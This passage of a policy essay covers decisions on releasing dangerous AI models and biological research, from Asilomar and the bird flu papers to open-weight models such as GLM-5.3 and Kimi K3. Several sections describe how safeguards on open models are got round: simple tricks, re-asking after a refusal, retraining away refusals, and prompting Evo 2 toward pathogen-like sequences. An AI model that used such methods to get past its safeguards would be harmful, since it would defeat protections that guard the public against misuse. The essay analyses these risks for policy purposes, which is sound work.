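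A short replication lag makes the decision less important but doesn't change which choice is better. If a rival will publish an equivalent model in two months, waiting avoids only 1.67 units of harm, but the public also goes without the benefits for only two months, so the break-even stays at 10 units a year. Publishing early gains the public little when someone else will soon publish, a point often forgotten by researchers who call withholding pointless for the same reason. The developer may lose much more than the public by waiting, because the rival gets the credit and the customers.

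The example assumes that harm builds up steadily. For a technology that might cause one enormous disaster, the developer would instead have to multiply the size of the disaster by its probability in each month, and the result would depend mostly on that probability, which nobody knows.

### What defenders did with five months

Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview is a real example of this kind of delay. About five months after the Mythos announcement, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the restriction had given defenders a head start, but that malicious hackers now had a similarly capable model in GLM-5.3. The article appeared on Anthropic's own website, and Anthropic benefits if people think the restriction worked, but Epoch AI's scores also put GLM-5.3 only a little below Mythos Preview.

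A security fix protects nobody until users install it. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested how attackers could exploit that delay in Firefox, a web browser with about 200 million users. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes the code of its security fixes before it sends users the update. The AI model GLM-5.3 used the published code to identify the flaws and build working attacks on six recent versions of the browser, for about $1,000 of computing each. An attacker could have used them to steal files and passwords from people who only visited a web page. Publishing the code later could give attackers much less time, which is a case for a brief delay even in open-source software.

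Five months was too short for many defenders. BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* notes that Anthropic expected that securing critical infrastructure might take years. In October 2026 so many critical flaws became public at once that people called the month "Black October". Lambert's *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) takes reports of overstretched security teams as a sign that the system was working, because more people were repairing flaws, but expects the number of new flaws to keep rising for a long time. The outcome lies between the first two rows of the table, because defenders with access to the model used the delay well and the rest had to start late.

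### Why nobody can take weights back

AISI points out that once people have copied the weights to their own computers, the developer permanently loses every means of control that a hosted service has. Z.ai acknowledged before releasing GLM-5.3 that it would not be able to control how people changed or used the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

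Licences don't restore much control. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Chinese researchers used Meta's open models for military purposes, which the licence forbade. Meta could sue a company that broke the terms, but it would first have to discover the use, and a foreign army is unlikely to appear in an American court.

A developer that waits can also change its mind. Suppose, in the example above, that the benefits are worth 6 units a year, and six months of testing show that misuse after the fix would do 12 units of harm a year instead of 4. A developer that has waited can keep the model closed, while one that published at once has caused a net loss of 6 units a year, which continues until people stop using the model or a rival releases something just as dangerous. This is a good reason to wait when a few months of testing could settle the question, but a weak reason to wait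 indefinitely, because people keep losing the benefits while the developer learns nothing new.

Z.ai did wait briefly. The journalists Baptista and Chen reported that it announced GLM-5.3 in August and said the public release would follow in about two weeks, after security assessments and work on the model's safeguards. It also planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. Z.ai can enforce that restriction on its own servers, but not on someone who has downloaded the weights and removed the safeguards. When Fasano and colleagues tested the model, simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time.

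### Safeguards that survive retraining

Irreversible release would matter less if developers could build in safeguards that nobody could remove. The most common safeguard is to train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can usually train it to stop refusing. Often they don't even need to retrain it. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got round this by asking again. NIST (2026) found GLM-5.2 potentially harder to trick with cleverly worded requests than other Chinese open models, but added that people who run such a model themselves can circumvent its safeguards regardless. Özcan and colleagues also describe research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while adapting it to harmless work, and standard tests often missed the change.

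Researchers have tried to make models resist retraining that would restore a dangerous ability. One approach simulates such attacks during training and adjusts the weights until the attacks make little progress. The resulting models resisted the attacks their designers had tried, but other researchers broke several of the defences by changing the retraining settings. The designer has to anticipate every method, and an attacker with a private copy can keep trying new ones unnoticed.

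Filtering the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, has lasted better because retraining must then add knowledge the model never had. But filtering offers little protection against hacking. AISI concluded in July 2026 that no current approach guarantees safety, but that using several together could meaningfully reduce the risk.

Hedlin is more hopeful. He wants the US government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set performance and safety standards, and to share the resulting safeguards with China, much as the United States once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. The money might well speed up research on safeguards, but a new safeguard can protect only models not yet released, and people will still be able to run the unprotected ones they have already downloaded.

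## How well have biologists governed dangerous findings?

Biologists have made decisions about dangerous research for more than fifty years, much longer than AI developers have. They did best when they agreed to pause experiments that few people could yet do, and worst when they tried to withhold part of a finished result.

### The moratorium and Asilomar

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium common in laboratories and human intestines. The virus caused tumours in hamsters, and nobody knew whether it could do the same in people. Cobb (2025) recounts in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* that Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory telephoned Berg to object. Berg dismissed the worry at first, but dropped the experiment after talking it over with colleagues.

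By 1973 other scientists had learned to join genes from different organisms and grow them in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. In July 1974 Berg and several colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes the first as giving bacteria a type of resistance that their species did not already have, and the second as joining genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to each other. Many scientists protested, but everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

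Berg asked biologists to stop the experiments but placed no limits on what they published, whereas Szilard had asked physicists to continue their experiments and withhold the results. Berg's request was probably easier to accept, because scientists could not lose credit for a discovery while everyone had stopped looking for it.

The pause lasted seven months, until about 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, with a few lawyers and 16 journalists. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) records their agreement that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. There were four levels of precaution, from ordinary good practice (no eating or smoking in the laboratory) to sealed rooms with airlocks, filtered air and compulsory showers.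 For riskier experiments, scientists also had to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments were too dangerous for any existing laboratory, including copying DNA from the most harmful pathogens. The statement called this a first assessment and recognised that later evidence might show many of the dangers to be smaller or less likely than people feared.

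The conference almost ended without an agreement. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes a last morning of shouted amendments, when Berg called the final vote after the lunch bell had rung. Four or five people voted against, including James Watson, who had signed the letter that started the pause. The evening before, a lawyer had explained how courts might hold the scientists liable for an accident, and Fredrickson thinks this made them more determined to settle the matter themselves. The day after the vote, a new committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

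Fredrickson, who soon became director of NIH, oversaw the full NIH Guidelines of 1976. They combined four levels of physical containment with three levels of biological containment. At the middle biological level, no more than about one bacterium in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory.

Federal, state and local lawmakers proposed laws on the subject, but none passed, according to the National Library of Medicine. NIH did not need a law, because it paid for the vast majority of the research and could withdraw the money. Companies that took no NIH money complied voluntarily. Biologists thus governed themselves with the backing of a powerful funder, although the moratorium had worked without any threat.

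The early fears about recombinant DNA turned out to be "greatly overstated" (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). Specialists who met in 1977 concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous pathogen. NIH did not substantially relax its rules until the end of 1978, so for a year or more they were stricter than the evidence required. This delayed some research, but rules that nobody could relax would have done much more damage. NIH did change the rules in response to the evidence, and scientists went on to use the technique to make human insulin and vaccines.

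### What Asilomar left out

The meeting dealt only with accidents. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told the participants that recombinant DNA was "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare" but that they would not discuss this. One working group had written that military use might be the greatest danger and wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against it, but the organisers refused. Baltimore explained that participants disagreed over whether banning some research outright would violate freedom of inquiry. Berg offered a compromise, that some experiments should not be done with the containment then available.

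Cobb points out that Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who had helped persuade President Nixon to give up biological weapons, was not at Asilomar. The Soviet Union had already begun a secret programme to make weapons with the new technique. A stronger statement at Asilomar would probably not have stopped it, but leaving weapons out had a lasting effect on the rules. Airlocks and weakened bacteria protect people from a careless scientist but not from a hostile one who reads the results in a journal. The participants even promised to give the safer bacteria to any interested researcher.

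The scientists at Asilomar had good reason to take accidents seriously, since they and their staff would have been the first to fall ill. They had less reason to worry about misuse by strangers, and a rule against publishing would have hurt their careers. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that scientists can agree on how to work safely, but almost no evidence that they can agree on what to keep secret.

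### Mousepox, 1918 influenza and horsepox

In 2001 an Australian team published a paper in the *Journal of Virology* about a mousepox virus it had accidentally produced while trying to make a contraceptive for wild mice. The virus killed even many vaccinated mice. Mousepox doesn't infect people, but it is related to smallpox. The researchers published the result partly as a warning, and most of the argument about whether they should have done so came afterwards. In 2003 a group of journal editors announced that they would sometimes reject or change a paper if its potential harm outweighed its benefits. The US government then set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that could recommend cuts to papers but not order them.

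The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity faced its first test in 2005, after scientists had reconstructed the influenza virus that killed tens of millions of people in 1918. Days before *Science* was due to print the paper, officials asked the board to review it. The members voted unanimously for publication. The journal's editor, Donald Kennedy, later wrote that he would have published it even if they had objected, unless the government had classified the work. The board's review was therefore not much of a check.

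In 2018 a Canadian team described how it had recreated horsepox, a relative of smallpox that scientists believe is extinct in nature. The team hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine, and a company paid for the work. Critics feared that the paper would help someone recreate smallpox. Two leading journals turned it down, but *PLOS ONE* accepted it after the journal's committee on dual-use research approved it. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse, because one willing journal was enough to publish the paper after others had refused it.

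### The bird flu papers

The most serious dispute concerned H5N1, a strain of bird flu. By 2011 it had killed more than half of the roughly 600 people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison then produced versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They wanted to know whether H5N1 could cause a pandemic and which changes in the virus health officials should watch for. NIH had funded both projects. Local committees had checked the containment, but no federal body had decided in advance whether the results would be safe to publish.

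Fouchier's team submitted its paper to *Science* and Kawaoka's to *Nature*. In December 2011 the advisory board recommended that the journals print the general conclusions and leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. It had never asked for this before. The journals would consider doing so only if the government found a way to give the full papers to scientists and health officials who needed them.

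The US government couldn't find a way to cut details from the flu papers and share them only with selected researchers. Someone would have had to decide which of the world's flu researchers qualified, and then stop them from passing the details on. American export rules made this harder, because they exempt research that scientists publish openly but not research that they share with selected foreigners. Any details cut from the papers would therefore have come under export control, and people in Asian countries with outbreaks, who needed them most, might have had to wait for licences. Freedom-of-information law could have forced NIH to release an unclassified document that it held. Officials couldn't simply classify Fouchier's work either, since he had done it in the Netherlands.

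Redaction also came late, after Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and reviewers and colleagues had seen the manuscripts. Countries where H5N1 was circulating also objected on grounds of fairness. Indonesia had stopped sharing virus samples a few years earlier because it received little of the benefit, and governments had only just negotiated an agreement that promised such countries a fairer return.

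In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought 22 people, many of them flu researchers, to Geneva. Most favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The US government then asked its own board to reconsider. By then Kawaoka and Fouchier had revised their papers, and Fouchier had explained that his virus was less deadly to ferrets than many press reports had implied. The board also heard a classified briefing. On 30 March it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's.

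One of the six, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained in a letter to NIH that it had arranged the meeting to produce that result. The complaint is hard to dismiss, because most of the scientists who understood the papers well enough to advise on them also did similar research. But even if the papers were as dangerous as the board first thought, it had a good reason to change its mind, because redaction would have kept the details from health officials and might not have kept them from anyone else. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, six months after the board had first objected.

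The Dutch government meanwhile told Fouchier that he needed an export licence before he could send the final manuscript to *Science*, under European rules meant to stop the spread of weapons. Fouchier objected that this was censorship of basic research but eventually applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in April 2012. Erasmus Medical Center challenged the licence requirement in court and lost in 2013, when a judge ruled that the exemption for basic research did not cover the paper. In 2015 an appeals court set that ruling aside without deciding whether scientists need a licence to publish. The Dutch government had claimed a power to block the paper that the American board never had, but it did not block it.

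Flu researchers tried to repeat the success of Berg's 1974 moratorium. In January 2012, 39 of them announced a 60-day halt to this kind of work, which they later extended for about a year. According to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*, the halt ended in January 2013, a month before the US government issued new rules. The researchers kept their promise. But Berg's moratorium had come before most of the disputed experiments, and by the time the flu researchers stopped, the two most disputed experiments were already finished. The halt gave governments time to write rules for the next project but did not address the papers on those two experiments.

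### American rules since 2014

After H5N1, American officials tried to make the decision before the experiment instead of before publication. They have rewritten the rules several times since.

| Date | Step | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Funding pause | No new money for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous |
| 2017 | Review framework | The health department reviews such proposals before funding them |
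| May 2024 | Combined policy | Universities must screen a wider range of pathogens and experiments |
| May 2025 | Executive order | Agencies suspend "dangerous gain-of-function" research until a new policy exists |
| July 2026 | New policy | Agencies may not fund research with any of seven outcomes |

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger trait. Most of it is harmless, but some could make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic, and the dispute is about that small part. The US government paused funding for some of this work in 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, including one that may have exposed dozens of workers to anthrax. In 2017 it replaced the pause with case-by-case review, but only a handful of projects reached the reviewers.

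Outsiders could see little of how the reviewers decided. *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor, found that the health department still did not share key information about its risk reviews with the public. In 2023 GAO had asked for standard definitions and for details of who the reviewers were, and by December 2025 the department had provided neither. The report also found wide agreement that the research can be dangerous and that it has taught scientists how pathogens spread and cause disease. After more than a decade, there was still no agreement on how far it had led directly to vaccines or treatments, which is the main argument for taking the risk.

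The 2024 policy came closest to satisfying both sides. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that the policy covered more experiments than the old rules but fewer than the government had first proposed. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had long wanted stricter control, gave it an A minus (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024), though he was disappointed that details of the reviews would stay secret. Scientists who feared that regulation would hinder useful research were mostly optimistic too.

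Universities had a year to prepare for a new U.S. policy on overseeing risky biological research, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the government's *Implementation Guidance for the United States Government Policy for Oversight* (2024). On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order to replace it. Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported, but other experts thought its wording was vague enough to stop fairly safe studies. NIH then told the scientists it funded to review their own work. According to a notice reproduced by the University of Maine, NIH would end its support for risky research in "countries of concern" or where oversight was inadequate, and suspend the rest. It suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the controversy.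 Critics point out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable.

The replacement, the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came more than a year later. It forbids federal agencies to fund work that is likely enough to produce one of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen more harmful or transmissible, widening the range of hosts it infects, helping it overcome vaccines or treatments, and recreating an extinct pathogen. The policy covers any organism that meets the definition, whereas earlier rules relied partly on lists of named pathogens.

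Scientists must declare in writing whether their work might have such an outcome. If it might, a single national review board has about 90 days to advise whether the plan will avoid that outcome. The board may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations that reported no danger. If it audits a full quarter at random, a scientist who makes three false declarations has about a 58 per cent chance of having at least one examined. Agencies can cut off a scientist for up to five years for breaking the rules.

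It is hard to tell which research the policy forbids. A vaccine researcher may need to know whether a virus can mutate to escape a new vaccine, and a careful test of this could produce a forbidden outcome. A footnote says officials should weigh the medical benefits against the harm, but doesn't explain how. Lipsitch thinks agencies could apply the policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The biosecurity specialist Gigi Gronvall, who had praised parts of the 2024 policy, thinks the new one is meant to frighten scientists away from infectious disease research in general. ASM (2026), the American microbiologists' society, warns that the bans will make it harder to respond to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research,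 tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should instead invest in safer laboratories and better training. When people who want more control and people who want less both find a rule unclear, cautious scientists will probably give up useful projects while confident ones carry on.

Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to publish detailed guidance, and universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the suspended projects on hold until NIH sets its own requirements.

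The new policy would almost certainly have prevented NIH from paying for the two bird flu projects, and would have ruled out federal money for the 1918 reconstruction that the advisory board unanimously approved for publication. It would not have stopped the horsepox project, because a company funded it and a Canadian laboratory carried it out. American universities that receive federal money must now report privately funded work of this kind, but extending the ban to that work would take an act of Congress. The policy also contains little about publication beyond a suggestion that journals "could consider" stricter review of risky manuscripts. Journal editors promised roughly the same thing in 2003.

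The NIH Guidelines that came out of Asilomar are also due for replacement. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), a draft published in August, would drop some paperwork for low-risk research and extend the rules to all hazardous biological material. The present rules cover recombinant and synthetic genetic material, so a laboratory that grows an unmodified natural pathogen can fall outside them, whereas the draft would include it (NIH comparison, 2026).

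### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in *Science* asked their colleagues never to create mirror bacteria, which nobody yet knows how to make. Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from one form and their DNA from the other. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. The group argued, in the article and a technical report of about 300 pages, that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that the predators that normally control bacteria might be unable to eat it. It could then spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

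Some of the authors had wanted to make mirror cells themselves. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, gave up her own work toward making them after talking to specialists in immunology and ecology. The group thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away. It asked funders not to support work on creating mirror life unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe. The group did not object to research on individual mirror molecules, which may make long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

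Scientists discussed the proposal at a meeting for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary in February 2025, and at conferences in Paris and Manchester later that year. They disagreed most about where the research should stop. Chemists can build mirror proteins without danger, but each larger piece of mirror machinery, such as one that makes proteins by itself, brings scientists closer to building a whole mirror cell. In July 2026 the American policy barred agencies from funding the creation of mirror organisms. According to 虎嗅网, no government has passed a law against the research, and scientists are still divided over a ban.

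Holding back from making mirror cells is the closest biologists have come to trying Bill Joy's relinquishment. It has gone well so far, largely because few laboratories could even attempt a mirror cell, nobody has built a career or a product on one, and chemists can make most of the useful molecules without it. The warning also gave little help to would-be attackers, who would still have to do ten years of research at the frontier of biology. The test will come if someone gets close, because stopping would then mean abandoning a nearly finished discovery, a choice Joliot faced in 1939 when he decided to publish.

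### AlphaFold 3

Biologists now also have to decide what to do with AI models trained on proteins and DNA. In March 2024 more than 90 scientists who design proteins with AI published voluntary commitments, including one to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. Screening orders is a sensible check, because a design on a computer can't infect anyone until a laboratory makes it, but the scientists who signed were the people least likely to need checking.

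Two months later Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs described AlphaFold 3 in *Nature*. The model predicts the shapes of proteins and how they fit together with DNA, drugs and other molecules. The previous version had been open, but the companies released only a description of the method for this one and a website limited to a few predictions a day. *Nature* normally expects authors to share their code. More than a thousand scientists signed a letter protesting that nobody could properly check or build on the work. One of the paper's reviewers said he had asked for the code and never received it.

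*Nature*'s editors defended the exception partly on grounds of biosecurity, and DeepMind had consulted more than 50 specialists about the risks. But Isomorphic Labs uses the model to develop drugs, and the website did not let people test most new drug molecules. That restriction protects a business much better than it protects the public. After the protest, DeepMind promised to release the code within six months. It did so in November 2024 and offered the weights to academics who applied. By then several groups had built similar models from the published description. One of these, Boltz-1, came out the same month for anyone to use, including companies. The restriction gave Isomorphic Labs a lead of a few months and had no visible effect on security.

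### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, took the opposite approach in February 2025 with Evo 2, a model trained on the DNA of more than 100,000 species. It published the weights, code and training data, but first removed from the data the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals, plants and other complex organisms. Evo 2 did badly on tests involving those viruses as a result. O'Brien and colleagues tried similar filtering on language models.

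James Black, Jaspreet Pannu and colleagues tested the safeguard in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025). They retrained Evo 2 on genetic data from 110 viruses that infect humans, and it became better at predicting the sequences of related viruses it had never seen. On one task relevant to misuse it scored about 0.6, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect result is 1, so the ability it regained was weak. The developers of a test called GeneBreaker reported the same year that, without any retraining, they could get Evo 2 to produce sequences closely resembling known pathogens in up to 60 per cent of attempts. Because anyone can already look up the known sequences, the danger would come from a model that could reliably design new ones that work.

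Filtering slowed these researchers down very little, because the data that Arc left out are in public databases. It still seems worth doing when it takes so little effort, but Epoch AI found in 2025 that only about 3 per cent of 375 biological models had any safeguards.

A proposal published in *Science* in February 2026, *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, tries to solve this by controlling the data instead of the models. More than a hundred researchers supported it. It would sort biological data into five levels, much as the Asilomar participants sorted experiments. Nearly all data would stay open. The highest levels would cover new measurements that show how changes to a virus's genes affect its ability to spread, cause disease or escape immunity. Approved scientists could work with these on secure computers without downloading them. Data that is already public can't be recalled,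 and researchers in poorer countries may reasonably fear that they will wait longest for approval, as they would have with the bird flu papers.

The American policy of July 2026 does not ban purely computational research, even the design of new organisms, unless a foreign "entity of concern" is involved. It leaves such work to the scientists, though a group of officials will monitor the field, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The rules on experiments apply once someone in a federally funded laboratory plans to make what an AI model designed.

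Controlling access to new data is more likely to work than keeping models secret. Berg's moratorium succeeded when few laboratories could do the experiments, and the Guidelines succeeded because one agency paid for most of them. Neither condition holds for AI models. Companies and universities in many countries can build or retrain them, and copying AlphaFold 3 took only months. But the most dangerous measurements still come from experiments with live viruses in a fairly small number of specialised laboratories, many of which depend on public money. Their funders could make controlled access a condition of the grant, so that researchers would agree to it before they began the experiment or had a paper to publish.

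## How AI developers have changed what they release

Many American biologists depended on one funder, which could attach conditions to its grants. The leading AI developers answer to investors and customers instead, and have largely chosen for themselves what to publish. Several have reversed their choices, usually citing safety, though competition and cost often explain the timing better. People can now download much stronger models than they could in 2020, and outside safety evaluators see more than they used to, but American companies explain less about how they build their models.

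### OpenAI's promise

When it launched, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a non-profit that could focus on benefiting humanity because it did not need to earn a financial return. It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, would share any patents with the world, and would collaborate freely with other institutions. Its backers had committed $1 billion, of which it expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. Fortune (2015) suggested that the founders were reacting against commercial laboratories, which often published their work but let business interests guide it.

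When OpenAI first promised openness, it encouraged publication without requiring it and did not mention trained weights. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, a founder and the research director, wrote to Elon Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short term because it helped recruitment. Musk agreed. OpenAI published the exchange in *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024), after Musk had sued it. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI had already told the public that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing but make it more important to share safety research.

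OpenAI changed its position for financial reasons before it did so for safety reasons. Training large models took far more computing than donors would pay for, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. OpenAI still published a detailed paper on GPT-3 in 2020 that gave the model's size and the sources of its training data.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes GPT-4 as a Transformer, the standard design for language models, trained on public and licensed data and then adjusted using human feedback. It withholds the model's size, hardware, data preparation, training method and the amount of computing used to train it, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". One chart shows that OpenAI had accurately predicted GPT-4's performance from much smaller models. But the chart gives the smaller models' computing only as a fraction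 of GPT-4's, so readers can't tell how much computing any of the models used.

OpenAI probably withheld technical details of GPT-4 mainly because of competition. Details such as the number of weights would not help someone write phishing emails. They would have helped only organisations able to train a comparable model, which in 2023 meant OpenAI's rivals and perhaps a few governments. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge in March 2023 that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition, though he expected that to change. OpenAI also said it would give more details to outsiders who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

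### Meta opens up, then closes

Meta became the best-known American supplier of open weights after its first LLaMA model leaked. Its licence for Llama 2 let most companies use the model commercially, and in July 2024 it published a version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that open models would be safer. He added that Meta lost no revenue by giving its models away, because it did not sell access to them, and that it wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed AI the way it already depended on Apple's rules for phone apps.

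Zuckerberg was more guarded in *Personal Superintelligence* (2025), writing that very advanced AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open sourced. Meta's leading model in October 2026, Muse Wonder, was closed.

Competition explains Meta's decision to close Muse Wonder more convincingly than danger does. Meta now competes with companies that sell access to their models, so Zuckerberg's 2024 argument, which was sound while Meta was not selling access, no longer applies. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, gave Muse Wonder 44 points on its general index in November, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 65. A developer worried mainly about misuse would have more reason to close a model at the frontier than one so far behind it.

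### DeepSeek and OpenAI's reply

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that worked through a problem at length before answering. It did not publish the training method, and it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning. It listed competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding the full reasoning. About four months later, on 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model of the same kind, with its weights, its full reasoning and a paper on how the company had trained it. The main technique was to give the model mathematics and programming problems and reward it for correct final answers.

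DeepSeek did not publish R1's training data, but it released the model under the MIT licence, which lets people use, alter and sell it with almost no conditions. It also expressly allowed others to train their own models on R1's answers. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper that September, after referees had asked for more detail about the data and the model's safety, whereas GPT-4's developers had not offered reviewers anything comparable.

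Eleven days after R1 appeared, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Reddit that he thought OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history over open source. He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that changing course was not the company's highest priority. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, under the similarly permissive Apache 2.0 licence. They were weaker than the closed GPT-5, which OpenAI launched two days later.

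Competition probably explains why OpenAI returned to open weights, since its concern about the dangers had hardly eased in those months. Altman still postponed the release in July for more safety tests. Releasing gpt-oss was also easier because it was not OpenAI's best model and did not threaten the company's main product.

### Kimi K3 and its licence

Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the top model, and DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, have also released strong ones. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), an issue brief from the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, attributes much of this lead to irregular American releases. Software developers can't plan to build on a company's open models if they don't know whether it will ever release another.

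Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, and the files take up 1.56 terabytes, too much for an ordinary laptop to store. According to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026), the company also published a detailed technical report and three of its tools for training models. It therefore made a good deal of its method public too.

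Kimi K3's licence was stricter than the one for Kimi K2 a year earlier. Willison (2026), who quotes the text in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, notes that Moonshot had dropped the name "modified MIT licence", though Lv uses it. A company that sells access to hosted models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates have taken in more than $20 million in any 12 months. The limit applies to all their revenue, including revenue unrelated to Kimi.

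| Model | Weights released | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (Meta) | July 2023 | Companies with more than 700 million monthly users at its launch need Meta's permission |
| R1 (DeepSeek) | January 2025 | Almost none |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | July 2025 | Products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the model's name |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Almost none |
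| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | Hosting companies with over $20 million in yearly revenue need an agreement with Moonshot |

A hospital can still run K3 for its own staff without paying Moonshot. But few organisations own suitable computers, so most users will reach the model through hosting companies, and Moonshot can ask those companies for a share. On release day, seven companies already offered K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million tokens sent and $15 per million received. The Manhattan Institute expects competition between hosts to push the price of open models towards the cost of the computing. That effect will be weaker if large hosts have to pay Moonshot.

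### Why Chinese companies release weights

A shortage of chips is one reason Chinese companies publish their models' weights. Three days after Moonshot unveiled K3, it stopped accepting new subscribers because demand had overwhelmed its computers, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. American export controls make it hard for Chinese companies to buy enough advanced chips to serve customers while also training the next model. Publishing the weights lets companies with more chips serve some of those customers.

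Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that open release attracts investors and skilled staff, and may bring Alibaba more cloud computing customers. DeepSeek's success showed other Chinese start-ups how much attention a free model could win. A little-known company has more to gain from this attention than OpenAI does, and less revenue to lose. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that closed models offered only a temporary advantage.

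Some of these companies may also have spent less to catch up by copying from competitors. Govrin's *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules* reports that OpenAI accused DeepSeek in January 2025 of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic accused Moonshot in February 2026 of training on 3.4 million exchanges with Claude. If Anthropic's accusation is true, Moonshot gave away some capabilities that were expensive for Anthropic to develop and much cheaper for Moonshot to copy.

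The Chinese government could stop the releases but has so far allowed them. Webster argues that it has not settled how to balance openness against control. The companies are not firmly committed to openness either. Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025, only through its own services, and Moonshot tightened its licence once other companies could make substantial money from its model. Both decisions suggest that these companies publish weights when it suits their business, as Meta did.

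The leading American companies mostly keep their old models closed, which also suggests commercial motives. GPT-4, for example, is far weaker than models that anyone can now download, so publishing its weights would add very little to what criminals can do. The Manhattan Institute attributes the secrecy partly to fear of distillation, though a rival would gain little by copying a model weaker than Kimi K3. Old weights might still reveal design choices that a company continues to use. Musk's xAI is a partial exception, having published Grok-1 in 2024 and Grok 2.5 in 2025.

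### Publishing results but not methods

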